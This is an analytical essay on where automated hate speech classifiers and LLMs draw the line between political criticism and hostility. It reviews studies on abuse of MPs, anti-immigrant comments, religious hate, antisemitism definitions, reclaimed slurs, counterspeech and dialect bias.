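In *Hostility Detection in UK Politics*, Pandya, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared LLMs with smaller trained classifiers on 3,320 tweets sent to 18 British MPs. The models judged whether each tweet was hostile and, in a second task, whether the hostility concerned race, gender, religion or none of these. On the first task, the best trained classifier, a version of RoBERTa already trained on 13 hate speech datasets, had an average F1 of 0.73. LLaMA 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.71 without a definition of hostility and 0.73 with one. The definition helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its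 score from 0.59 to 0.71.

Both LLMs were already old when the paper came out, so these scores don't show what models can do in late 2026. Törnberg and Chueri tested a newer model, GPT-4.1, but on incivility in politicians' own tweets, not abuse sent to politicians.

Pandya and colleagues drew the line between criticism and hostility in a different place from the DoDo team. They counted "he is a lousy politician" as not hostile, and told annotators that swearing alone did not make a tweet hostile. But in one of their examples of hostility, the writer asks an MP "What planet do you live on?", lists the rises in fuel and energy bills, and says that people are still "f**ked". Under the DoDo rules this would almost certainly be criticism, since it is an angry complaint about the government's record. A model that correctly applied the definition from one dataset would therefore be marked wrong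 on some tweets in the other.

Newer prompts have the same difficulty. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a paper on how prompts for LLMs adapt, includes one with worked examples of toxic and insulting comments. It labels as insults both "Stupid publicity stunt by another do nothing legislature" and a remark that Donald Trump is "in way over his head" and full of "childish bluster". It gives no label to a sarcastic proposal to name a prison wing for wayward politicians after Brian Mulroney, a former Canadian prime minister, though suggesting that a politician belongs with criminals is arguably a harsher attack than calling his bluster childish. The DoDo guidelines excuse "idiot leader" because of the complaint around it, but this prompt labels milder words as insults in remarks that are just as clearly about politics. An LLM that followed either set of instructions perfectly could still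 remove posts that the other would protect.

### Should office-holders tolerate harsher language?

Many people would accept that calling a minister a liar is different from calling a neighbour one. Ministers have power over others, chose public life, and can usually reply to a large audience. Voters also have to be able to say that a minister is incompetent or dishonest, because those are reasons to vote against her. European courts have accepted roughly this argument, and give people more freedom to criticise politicians than to criticise private individuals.

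The argument that public figures should tolerate harsher criticism because they hold power is strongest for remarks about how they do the job. Calling an MP "corrupt" may be false and hurtful, but it bears on whether she should hold office. A racial slur or a threat to her children has no bearing on that, so her power is no reason to tolerate either. An insult like "brainless pig" is harder to judge. It has almost nothing to do with her work, but it is a familiar way of expressing contempt for a government, and a single case probably does little harm to a minister. Thousands of such messages in a week can do far more, but a classifier that judges one post at a time cannot take their number into account.

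The case for extra tolerance is also weaker for other public figures. A footballer is famous but doesn't govern anyone, and a local journalist may have little power or protection. The DoDo researchers applied the same definition of abuse to MPs and footballers, which made the groups easier to compare but didn't account for this difference.

Politicians disagree about what they should have to accept. Bergia and Weinberg (2026) surveyed 519 MPs around the world in *When the public turns hostile*, a report for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments. Of these MPs, 44% considered violence from the public part of political life, while 56% rejected the idea. "Violence" here includes online insults as well as threats and physical attacks. The report treats vigorous criticism as essential to democracy, but warns that people can come to accept intimidation by calling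 it criticism.

Pedersen, Petersen and Thau (2025), in *Online Abuse of Politicians*, tested what politicians consider abusive by showing critical, insulting, threatening and sexist comments to more than 700 Danish office-holders. Left-leaning politicians found the comments more abusive than right-leaning ones did, and women generally objected more than men did. On average, the politicians objected more when the target was a woman, but whether the target belonged to their own party made little difference. A platform that relied on politicians' own complaints would therefore give some of them more protection than others against the same words.

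There are reasons to consider the target's gender. In *Gendered Perceptions and the Costs of Political Toxicity*, Eady and Rasmussen argue that women politicians face attacks that they and others see as prejudiced and as attempts to push them out of office. Tolerating those attacks because politicians are powerful would make it harder for some people to become politicians.

Still, much of the hostility is a response to what politicians do. The Loop's *Online toxicity and political equality* describes a study of 875,028 Twitter messages between citizens and candidates in Germany's 2021 election campaign. Candidates' behaviour strongly predicted how much toxicity they received, while traits such as gender and migration background affected what form it took. This fits the idea that some rude messages are a crude way of holding politicians to account, though it doesn't show that the candidates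 deserved them.

### Does abuse drive people out of public life?

The main democratic argument against telling politicians to put up with abuse is that voters also lose something if it makes politicians leave or keep quiet. Surveys suggest that this happens. In a survey of British MPs for a parliamentary inquiry into their security, reported in the Diss Express' *Speaker warns that abuse and threats are undermining democracy*, 96% had experienced abuse. One in five had hesitated to debate or vote on an issue because of the abuse they expected, 29% had considered not standing again, and 17% had considered resigning. In Collignon and Rüdig's *Written evidence* to the same inquiry, 27% of candidates had considered not standing because of harassment, and half had avoided certain policy issues for fear of abuse.

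Some of these figures count people who considered resigning, but none shows how many left because of abuse. People with the worst experiences may also be more likely to answer a survey, which would exaggerate the problem. But a survey of sitting MPs could understate it, because it leaves out everyone who has already quit or decided never to stand. The reports of changed behaviour are more telling than the reports of abuse, because when an MP avoids a debate, their constituents go unrepresented in it.

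The surveys are less useful for deciding which posts a platform should remove, because they combine insults with threats, and sometimes with false information and encounters in the street. Bergia and Weinberg's figure of 71% of MPs experiencing violence covers everything from degrading language to physical attack. A platform could protect politicians by acting firmly on threats and leaving up insults such as "idiot leader" if threats cause most of the withdrawal, but this would not be enough if the volume of contempt causes it.

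Ordinary citizens seem less easily deterred. In *Exposure to online abuse of politicians does not scare citizens away*, Pedersen, Petersen and Thau showed examples of such abuse to participants in an experiment with 2,000 Danes. Seeing it did not make them less willing to take part in politics, regardless of their gender or how much they disliked conflict, and there were some signs that it made them more willing. However, the participants only read a few insults aimed at a politician, which is very different from receiving them every day.

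## When does criticism of a policy, state or religion become hostility to a people?

A minister is one identifiable person, so readers can usually tell whom an insult is about. Words like "China", "Islam" and "immigration" are more ambiguous. In "China hid the outbreak", "China" almost certainly means the government, but in "China is taking over our neighbourhood" it probably means Chinese people. Someone who dislikes an ethnic or religious group can attack its state or faith instead, knowing that platforms allow this.

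A classifier that treats every attack on China as an attack on Chinese people will remove ordinary political argument, including posts by Chinese critics of their own government. One that assumes "China" always means the state will leave up abuse of people who have no connection to the Chinese government.

### The Chinese government and Chinese people

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, anger at the Chinese government and abuse of East Asian people often appeared under the same hashtags. Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020). They collected English tweets with hashtags such as #wuhan and #chinavirus, and pairs of trained annotators labelled 20,000 of them. They defined hostility as abuse of, or intense negativity towards, an East Asian person, group, state or institution, and criticism as a negative judgement that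 stopped short of abuse. They replaced the hashtags with neutral placeholders so that annotators would judge the writer's words rather than the hashtag.

The annotators agreed moderately well about hostility (kappa 0.53) but poorly about criticism (0.27). When a pair disagreed, an expert decided, and in 347 cases the expert chose a label that neither annotator had picked. Most often in these cases, one annotator had chosen hostility, the other had seen nothing negative to label, and the expert chose criticism.

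Under the guidelines, negativity towards a state is usually criticism and negativity towards a people is usually hostility, but the way a remark is framed can matter more than its target. The researchers classify "the CCP hid information relevant to coronavirus" as criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. They classify "It's just like the CCP to hide information relevant to coronavirus" as hostility, because the framing turns an accusation into a derogatory remark.

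The first sentence alleges a particular act, which somebody could check, while the second alleges a bad character. If the target were "the Chinese", the second would be an ethnic stereotype. But the target is a ruling party, and people who oppose a party normally think it behaves badly as a rule, so it seems wrong to count the sentence as prejudice against East Asians.

Another of the guidelines' labels is harder to defend. They classify "It's not fair to blame Chinese scientists, blame their lying government" as hostility, presumably because of the word "lying". But the sentence explicitly moves the blame from people to a state, which is what someone worried about prejudice might ask for. A classifier trained on such labels will learn to treat contempt for a government as contempt for a people.

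The best classifier, a version of RoBERTa, had an overall F1 of 0.83. The neutral tweets raised this score, since they made up two-thirds of the data and the model correctly identified 92% of them. Its largest source of error was confusing hostility with criticism. For example, it labelled "gee, china was lying to us. what a bloody shock" as criticism, while the annotators had labelled it hostility. It is hard to say that the model was wrong here, and the researchers thought that its label might be better than the annotators' in 17% of the 340 errors they examined.

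The model also made clearer errors. It often labelled a tweet as hostile to East Asia when the writer was attacking India, the World Health Organization or the American government and only mentioned China. It had detected the hostile tone and the name but linked them wrongly. It also often missed prejudice aimed at a well-known East Asian person, such as Xi Jinping.

### Immigration policy and immigrants

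LLMs are much better than the models of 2020 at working out what a sentence is about, but they still have trouble telling criticism of a policy from hostility to a people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied comments posted on the official TikTok accounts of six German political parties between January 2024 and September 2025. After they removed duplicates and unusable comments, 277,902 comments in German remained, and an LLM picked out the 25,974 about immigration. The task was to find hostility towards immigrants without including criticism of immigration policy.

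The researchers began by asking ten annotators a single question: is this comment anti-immigrant? Agreement was very low, with a kappa of 0.175, and the annotators were inconsistent about where criticism of policy ended and hostility to a group began. The researchers then replaced the question with two:

- Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
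- Does it portray these groups negatively?

A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. Agreement rose to an alpha of 0.49 on 200 comments labelled by six people, and 0.43 on another 950 labelled by three.

The extra question may not be the only reason agreement rose. The researchers also recruited new annotators for the second version and dropped two of the eight after a qualifying test, one of them for disagreeing too much with the others. Removing such a person raises agreement whatever the question. The remaining six still disagreed more about negative portrayal than about whether a comment concerned immigration. Comments about immigrants and comments about immigration policy both count as concerning immigration, so the annotators still had to distinguish people from policies when they judged negative portrayal.

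Hakimi and colleagues gave both versions to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. It flagged 30.2% of the 25,974 comments with one question and 21.8% with two. The researchers think a single question lets the model label a comment hostile just because it contains immigration words and has a negative tone. "Berlin's asylum policy is a disgrace" has both, but its writer might want Germany to admit more refugees. With two questions, the model has to assess separately whether the comment portrays immigrants negatively.

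The results by topic mostly fit this explanation. The table covers only comments that both people and GPT-5.2 labelled, and shows the share each labelled anti-immigrant.

| Topic | Comments | People | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 62% | 34% |
| Personal hostility | 213 | 13% | 35% | 16% |
| Angela Merkel, her party and 2015 | 218 | 18% | 44% | 39% |
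| Violent crime | 66 | 44% | 65% | 48% |
| Islam | 38 | 66% | 87% | 63% |
| Border control | 51 | 33% | 78% | 82% |

However, the two prompts differed in their definitions as well as in the number of questions. Under the one-question prompt, GPT-5.2 had to flag opposition to immigrants "or immigration policies", so it may have been following instructions when it flagged an angry comment about asylum policy. The two-question prompt used a narrower definition that covered only the portrayal of people. Some of the drop from 30.2% to 21.8% must therefore be due to the change in definition, but the experiment can't show how much.

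Asking GPT-5.2 two questions instead of one brought it closer to human judgement, but it still flagged too many comments by the human standard. On the same 5,000 comments, people labelled 22.8% anti-immigrant, GPT-5.2 with two questions 28.1%, and GPT-5.2 with one question 40.0%. The near match between the two-question version's 21.8% and the 21.7% that people found in the test comments overstates their agreement, because the figures come from different sets of comments. The researchers had deliberately given people more of the comments that GPT-5.2 had already flagged.

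A classifier can flag the same share of comments as people do and still disagree with them about which ones to flag. On comments about Islam, GPT-5.2 with two questions flagged almost the same share as people did but agreed with them on only half of the comments. The one-question version flagged far more than people did but agreed with them on 68%.

### Why border control was so difficult

The researchers also tested Qwen3.5, an open model, using two questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. All four variants flagged border-control comments 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. Many of these comments were complaints about politicians. One commenter asked "Who caused this in 2015?", the year when Merkel's government let in large numbers of refugees. Another remarked only that the border had been protected before too.

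There were just 51 of these comments, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. On the 13 border comments that several annotators labelled, their agreement was hardly better than chance (alpha = 0.06), so it is also difficult to say how wrong the models were.

The 218 comments about Merkel, her party and 2015 provide stronger evidence. People labelled 18% of them anti-immigrant, while the four model variants labelled 39% to 58% that way. Annotators agreed more on this topic (alpha 0.50) than on border control. The models apparently often misclassified anger at the politician who admitted refugees as hostility to the refugees.

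But the definition might also help to explain the poor agreement on border control. The full version of the second question defines negative portrayal to include demands for stricter borders, deportation rhetoric, and blaming immigrants for social or economic problems, as well as hostility, stereotypes and xenophobic language. The guidelines' explanation of a "yes" answer repeats most of this list but omits stricter borders. An annotator could reasonably have followed either version.

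Consider three invented comments:

- "People whose asylum claims fail should have to leave."
- "Close the border until the courts have cleared the backlog."
- "Deport the lot of them, they're parasites."

The comment about parasites is abuse by any reasonable definition. The one about failed claims roughly describes existing German law, but an annotator could count it as deportation rhetoric. The one about the backlog is a demand for stricter borders, whatever its writer thinks of immigrants.

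Calls for deportation often express hostility, and an immigrant who reads hundreds of them under a party's video may not care much how politely each one is worded. A researcher measuring how unwelcoming a comment section is could sensibly use the broad definition and include them all. The definition is much less suited to deciding which comments a platform should remove, because removing all these calls would exclude one side of a debate that parliaments regularly hold.

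An independent expert who relabelled 120 of the comments seems to have used a narrower standard than the written one. In notes, the expert described some comments as taking a "restrictive position, but no clear derogation", and did not count them as anti-immigrant. The expert agreed with the majority of annotators on 88% of the comments and with Qwen3.5 on only 76%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had flagged a comment that the expert accepted. The model may have misunderstood these comments, or it may have applied the written standard more literally than people did.

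### Confident mistakes

To avoid running a large model on every comment, a platform could use one to label examples and then train a smaller, cheaper classifier on them. Hakimi and colleagues tested this approach using GPT-5.2, which labelled the whole set of 25,974 comments for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. They trained four small models on each set of labels and tested them against human judgements. Three of the four did better with the GPT-5.2 labels. One scored an average F1 of 0.77 with them and 0.73 with the human labels.

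The classifiers trained on LLM labels, though, were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. The share of errors made with confidence above 0.90 was 2% to 14% with human labels, 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's.

This matters if moderators review only the posts that a classifier labels with low confidence. If it wrongly flags a comment about border policy with 0.95 confidence, the platform might remove the comment without anyone reading it. A cheaper classifier with a better F1 could therefore do more damage to political debate, unless moderators also check some of its high-confidence decisions.

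### Islam and Muslims

Religions make claims about what is true and how people should live, and people must be free to reject those claims, including atheists, followers of other religions, and believers who want reform. Someone can think a doctrine is false or harmful without disliking the people who hold it, so the United Nations' working definition of hate speech leaves out statements about tenets of faith.

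*Addressing religious hate online* (Ramponi, Testa and colleagues, 2022) does not separate hostility to a religion from hostility to its followers. It defines religious hate as indiscriminate negative attitudes or emotions towards "a religion or its believers", and applies this definition to 3,000 Italian and 7,028 English tweets about Christianity, Islam and Judaism. Its scheme does, however, separate abuse of countries and governments from abuse of ethnic groups.

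In one tweet that they classify as hateful, the writer asks whether Muhammad and the Quran aren't "rather superfluous", given that the Bible and Christ came first. Many Muslims would find this insulting, but the tweet is about a prophet and a book and doesn't demean Muslims. Under the guidelines, claiming that one religion is superior to others is a mild form of hate. Much religious disagreement is over rival claims to the truth, so this rule could also cover statements of standard belief, such as a Muslim writing that the Quran corrects the errors of the Bible.

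A rule that protected every statement about Islam would fail in the opposite way, because some posts use "Islam" mostly to talk about Muslims. Another tweet in the dataset claims that "wherever islam has infiltrated, it has brought about more harm than good" and ends by calling Muslims a "bunch of sickos". An Italian tweet says that Islam slaughters and beheads Christians in Europe. It names a religion but describes acts that only people can commit, and it blames the whole faith for the crimes of a few.

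A post can be hostile to a people even when its tone is factual. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) point out that people often express hatred through factual claims, some of them true but used misleadingly. One of their examples is the claim that Africa is rich in natural resources but "they" use them only to make mud huts.

We can't tell from the labels Ramponi and colleagues use how much of their religious hate is criticism of doctrine. The most common label, "animosity", covers 381 of the 557 hateful Italian tweets and at least 351 of the 663 English ones. It includes claims of religious superiority, subtle stereotypes about believers, and Holocaust denial without open insults. A classifier trained on this label would learn to treat them all alike. *CONAN* (2019), a dataset of anti-Muslim messages and replies to them, has a similar problem. One of its topics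 is "criticizing Islamic culture", including religious events and clothes. The label applies only to messages already considered hateful, but its description would fit plenty of ordinary criticism.

Two Italian experts both labelled a fifth of the Italian tweets and agreed moderately about which were religious hate (kappa 0.57, before a third expert settled their disagreements). English-speaking crowd workers agreed poorly about whether a tweet was abusive at all (alpha 0.27). The best classifiers of 2022 had an average F1 of 0.66 in Italian and 0.65 in English, compared with 0.45 and 0.48 for labelling every tweet "not religious hate". They had learned to detect some religious hate, but not well enough for a platform to rely on them.

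More recent models still have trouble with how Muslims fit into other categories, such as immigrants. In the German TikTok study, people and GPT-5.2 disagreed on the comment "Muslim-free please". It is clearly hostile to a people, but many Muslims in Germany are not immigrants, so "not anti-immigrant" is a defensible label. A platform that screened only for anti-immigrant comments could therefore leave up an obvious attack on Muslims.

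### Israel and Jews

Criticism of Israel raises a similar problem. People can criticise the conduct of Israel's government and army as they would any other country's. But Israel also defines itself as a Jewish state, nearly half of the world's Jews live there, and some people say "Israel" or "Zionists" when they mean Jews in general.

Two definitions of antisemitism differ mainly over where criticism of Israel becomes hostility to Jews. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental organisation, adopted a working definition in 2016. This definition describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews", and gives examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) notes that the US State Department and many universities have adopted the IHRA definition. Scholars published the Jerusalem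 Declaration on Antisemitism in 2021 as an alternative. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews" and lists things that are not antisemitic in themselves.

| What a post does | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that Jews secretly control governments or the media | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| Holds Jews everywhere responsible for what Israel does | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
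| Criticises Israel as one might criticise any other country | Not antisemitic | Not antisemitic |
| Holds Israel to a standard not applied to other democracies | May be antisemitic, depending on context | Not antisemitic in itself |
| Opposes Zionism as a form of nationalism | May be antisemitic if it denies Jews self-determination | Not antisemitic in itself |

Supporters of the IHRA definition can argue that hostility to Jews often takes the form of hostility to Israel. If somebody accepts every nation's right to a state except the Jews', it is reasonable to ask why. Supporters of the Jerusalem Declaration can reply that many people, including Palestinians who lost their homes when Israel was founded, oppose Zionism for other reasons. People also routinely campaign against one country while ignoring worse ones, usually because they have some connection with it.

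Critics say the IHRA definition's examples about Israel blur the line between antisemitism and legitimate criticism, as Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) explain in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*. The Jerusalem Declaration handles borderline cases more carefully, but its distinctions often depend on context and on what the speaker meant, which makes it difficult to use in a classifier. Wiedemann and Wehrend chose the IHRA definition as their starting point.

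Another option is to leave out the disputed cases. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, worked with reports of incidents on American campuses. They kept the types of incident that count as antisemitic under both definitions, such as assaults on Jewish students and the use of old antisemitic images. They dropped reports whose only labels were denying Jews self-determination, demonising Israel, or boycott activity. This gives a model a clearer task, but its score doesn't measure how well it handles the cases people argue over most.

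### Applying the IHRA definition to tweets

In *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism*, Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019) found the IHRA definition too brief to use as written. For instance, it mentions classic stereotypes about Jews without listing them. They therefore wrote out the stereotypes and other implications in detail. They also asked annotators to rate how negative each tweet was towards Jews, Judaism or Israel, separately from whether it was antisemitic, so an annotator could record that a tweet was very hostile to Israel without calling it antisemitic. The two-question method for immigration works similarly.

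Pairs of annotators still differed on how many tweets were definitely or probably antisemitic. Among 247 tweets containing "Israel", one annotator found 31 and the other found 23. Among 172 tweets with "Jew" or a related word, the figures were 31 and 21. The researchers attribute the differences mostly to missing context, lapses in concentration and different readings of the tweets, and only rarely to different readings of the definition.

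One difficult tweet was about the film producer Harvey Weinstein, who had given an interview to a far-right journalist. The writer mentioned that Weinstein was Jewish and a Democrat, and said that members of "the ruling class" may despise the far right but still find it useful. Both annotators called the tweet probably antisemitic, because it could suggest that Jews run society and manipulate others. On reflection, the researchers saw that the text also allowed another reading, in which Weinstein belonged to the ruling class because he was rich and influential, and the writer mentioned his religion only to show how strange his choice of interviewer was.

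*Antisemitic Messages?* (Jikeli, Karali and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger dataset of tweets from 2019 to 2021, labelled by pairs of trained annotators. Anyone who called a tweet antisemitic had to say which part of the IHRA definition applied. Annotators could also tick a box to say that they disagreed with the definition about that tweet, which encouraged them to apply the definition rather than their own opinions. Kappa was 0.66 before the annotators discussed their disagreements, and the researchers dropped the few tweets on which they still could not agree.

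Of the 6,941 tweets in the final dataset, 18% were antisemitic. Among tweets found by searching for "Israel", the share was 13%, so the great majority were acceptable even under the IHRA definition. Among those found by searching for "ZioNazi", an insult combining "Zionist" and "Nazi", it was 88%. This high figure is unsurprising because the IHRA's examples of antisemitism include comparing Israeli policy to that of the Nazis.

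The "Israel" tweets came from a fairly quiet period, before the fighting of May 2021. The published labels record only what the IHRA definition implies, not whether the annotators thought it was right. A model trained on them can learn to apply the definition, but not to recognise where thoughtful people reject it.

Wiedemann and Wehrend used LLMs to look for 26 kinds of antisemitism in 125,718 German posts on Facebook and Telegram from the three months before and after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. They tested the models on 803 posts that an expert had labelled. A second person relabelled half of these and agreed with the expert at a kappa of 0.72. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, had an F1 of 0.83 when it was also given the account name.

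Other models gave very different results with the same detailed instructions. With account names included, Gemma 3 27B found 94% of the antisemitic posts, but 38% of the posts it flagged were not antisemitic. Gemma 4 26B was wrong about only 10% of the posts it flagged, but it missed more than half of the antisemitic ones. A platform could therefore change how much criticism of Israel it removes by switching models while keeping the same policy.

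The researchers found antisemitism on Facebook most often in posts about an alleged genocide by the Israeli army in Gaza. An accusation of genocide concerns a state's actions, and people can make it without any hostility to Jews, but they can also add that Jews have always been bloodthirsty. Whether posts between these extremes count as antisemitic probably depends heavily on the definition used, so the number of antisemitic posts partly reflects the choice of definition.

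### Meta's rule on "Zionist"

Platforms cannot drop difficult cases as researchers can. Meta used to treat "Zionist" as a substitute for "Jew" or "Israeli" only in narrow circumstances, such as when a post compared Zionists to rats. In July 2024 it announced that it would also remove attacks on "Zionists" that were not explicitly about the political movement and that used antisemitic stereotypes or threatened Jews or Israelis. Its examples included claims that Zionists run the world or control the media, comparisons with pigs or vermin, and calls for physical harm.

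Meta's rule on the word "Zionist" depends on what a post claims about Zionists. "Zionists control every newspaper" repeats an old conspiracy theory about Jews, with "Zionists" in place of "Jews", so Meta would remove it. "Zionists are wrong to think that Jews need their own state" is an argument about a political movement, so it would stay up. The rule also protects Israelis as people, which is reasonable because someone can oppose a government without wishing harm on its citizens.

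Posts are difficult to judge when they make a political accusation in language close to a stereotype. "Zionist donors have too much influence over Congress" could be a complaint about particular lobbying groups, some of which have many Christian supporters. It could also be a version of the claim that rich Jews secretly control governments. A moderator might be able to tell which from a link to a report on campaign spending, or from the account's other posts. A classifier that sees only the sentence has to guess, and always guessing the same way will be unfair to many people.

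## Why does it matter who is speaking, and whether the words are quoted?

Suppose someone posts "Look at all these dykes outside my window!" during a march. A lesbian about to join the march is probably delighted, while a man who wants it banned is probably insulting the marchers. The words and the target are the same in both cases, so a moderator can't use them to decide which post to remove.

A slur is a word that by convention demeans a group. Members of that group sometimes reclaim the word by using it in a friendly or defiant way. People also repeat slurs to report abuse or object to it. A classifier that flags every slur will therefore silence some of the people it is supposed to protect.

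### What makes a slur demeaning?

One philosophical account holds that the insult is part of a slur's meaning. *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2020) summarises Christopher Hom's 2008 version, in which a slur affects whether a sentence is true and is offensive whatever the speaker intends or believes. Roughly, anyone who applies a slur to a person claims that the person belongs to a certain group and deserves contempt for it. On this account, reclaimed use gives the word a second meaning without the contempt.

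The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue instead that slurs offend because they are socially prohibited. The people a slur refers to object to it, and anyone who says it anyway offends them by breaking the ban, whatever the word means. On this view, reclaimed use is an exemption from the ban for members of the group.

The prohibition account explains more easily why outsiders cannot join in. If a slur has acquired a friendly meaning, it isn't obvious why only some people may use it that way, since anyone can use either meaning of "bank". The account also explains why many people dislike hearing a slur even in a quotation. But societies also prohibit swear words such as "fuck", which do not demean a group. Defenders of the account still have to explain why people banned the slur, and the natural answer is that speakers used it to express contempt.

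The two accounts suggest different tasks for a classifier. If a reclaimed slur has a second meaning, the rest of the post may show which meaning the writer had in mind. If members of the targeted group are exempt from a ban on using it, the classifier needs to know whether the writer belongs to that group.

### Four ways people use slurs

Kurrek and colleagues turned Hom's distinctions into labels for Reddit comments. They collected comments containing one of three slurs, against gay men, Black people and transgender people, and had pairs of annotators sort them into four categories.

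| Use | Example | Comments | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Calling a man an ugly [slur] with greasy hair | 20,531 | 9% |
| Reclaimed | Calling on fellow [slur]s to march against "the tyranny of heteronormatives" | 553 | 68% |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed | Telling someone that a word is a slur and asking them not to use it | 16,729 | 35% |
| Another word with the same spelling | Praising a car's transmission | 1,998 | 32% |

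Only about half the comments were derogatory. The share would probably be higher in a random sample, because the researchers deliberately included forums that support the groups in question. Even so, reclaimed use was rare, and annotators disagreed about most of the comments that were eventually labeled as reclaimed.

Some of the disagreement came from missing information. The researchers reread 100 comments that annotators had labelled derogatory, this time with the full thread and the writer's history, and changed 44 of the labels. All the comments came from a forum where transgender people parody discussions of transgender topics. One writer, who had shouted about being "stuck in" a reality described with the slur, turned out to be transgender. A parody forum is unusually hard to label, so the error rate elsewhere is probably lower.

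The researchers also ran 100 comments of each kind through Perspective. In 2020, it gave reclaimed slurs and other non-derogatory uses about the same high toxicity scores as derogatory uses. One comment objecting to a slur scored 0.953 out of 1. It also called the other person "ignorant as hell", so a high score for rudeness was partly justified, but a platform that removed the comment would have sided with the person who used the slur.

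### Quoting hate in order to condemn it

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Similarly, someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses a slander, but someone who replies "The claim that Jews are born greedy comes from medieval stereotypes" only mentions it, even though both posts contain the same four words.

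Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models can distinguish using hateful words from mentioning them. They took hateful statements paired with replies, known as counterspeech, that human experts had written. Counterspeech often repeats part of the original statement, usually without quotation marks.

GPT-4, the strongest model tested, wrongly labelled 8.9% of the counterspeech as hate speech, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5 and about 20% for Perspective's toxicity score. GPT-4 made more mistakes when a reply concerned Jews (12%) or people of colour (9%) than when it concerned women or migrants (about 1% each). It also flagged replies with quotation marks more often than those without, but judging by the percentages, only seven replies had them.

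The researchers then gave GPT-4 a prompt that defined use and mention, explained that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave worked examples, and told the model to reason step by step. With this prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.6% of counterspeech, down from 8.9%, but it also caught less of the real hate speech, 77.6% compared with 80.0% before.

The new prompt's benefit depends on how common counterspeech is relative to hate speech. Per 1,000 posts of each kind, it would wrongly flag about 73 fewer counterspeech posts and miss about 24 more hateful ones. If hateful posts outnumbered counterspeech by more than about three to one, the extra misses would exceed the counterspeech posts saved. A platform might still prefer the new prompt, since wrongly removing someone's defence of a group may discourage others from speaking up. The drop in hate speech caught is also small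 enough that it could be due to chance.

People can also abuse the distinction. Someone could write "I'd never say that Jews are born greedy, but plenty of people do, and you have to wonder why." The writer is obviously trying to spread the claim while appearing only to report it. A classifier prompted to excuse every mention would excuse this one too.

LLMs newer than GPT-4 do well on HateCheck's English sentences, some of which are counterspeech. But in the Southeast Asian version, counterspeech was still among the hardest material for o3.

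### Anti-sexist tweets about British politicians

Counterspeech in a real political argument is messier than a reply written by an expert. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (Dutta and Banducci, 2025) examines tweets about female British MPs during political controversies in 2022. One controversy began when the Mail on Sunday reported a claim that Angela Rayner, then Labour's deputy leader, had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson in the House of Commons. People angry about the report had to mention Rayner's legs to say what was wrong with it, and many were rude.

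The researchers used five small open models, released between 2022 and 2024, to label each tweet sexist, anti-sexist or neither. The models labelled too many tweets sexist, often including anti-sexist ones. Mistral-7B had the best average F1 across the three labels, at only 0.54. The models were often as confident in their wrong labels as in their correct ones.

The scores may understate how well the models did, because the researchers chose labels in an unusual way. Three annotators labelled each of 510 tweets, and one annotator labelled each of the other 833. When the three split two to one, the researchers used the minority's label. If two people thought a tweet was neither sexist nor anti-sexist and the third thought it was anti-sexist, a model that agreed with the majority was marked wrong. The researchers did this to preserve views that a majority vote would hide, which is reasonable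 when studying disagreement but makes it hard to measure accuracy.

No tweet received both a "sexist" and an "anti-sexist" label. The annotators disagreed only about whether a tweet took a side at all. They were experts in gender studies who knew British politics, so ordinary moderators might do less well.

### When a dialect looks offensive

A classifier can also misjudge speakers who are neither using slurs nor discussing them. African American English is a dialect common among Black Americans, though many do not speak it and some other people do. Some words that sound rude in other dialects are ordinary in it. In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect consider the second sentence harmless.

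That example comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They trained one classifier on Davidson's 2017 tweets and another on the Founta set. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, then compared the classifiers' errors.

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | "Offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
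| Founta | "Abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Each percentage is the share of tweets that wrongly received a label, out of all those that should not have had it. Some of the mislabelled tweets were hate speech that the classifier mistook for something milder. The Davidson classifier also labelled 7.9% of rude or hateful tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

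These were errors even by the annotators' standard, so the classifiers had apparently learned to treat features of the dialect as signs of offence. But the annotators' labels were also questionable. In an experiment, the researchers asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". When they told a separate group of workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the figure fell to 33.1%. It was 30.1% when they encouraged workers to think about the writer's likely race.

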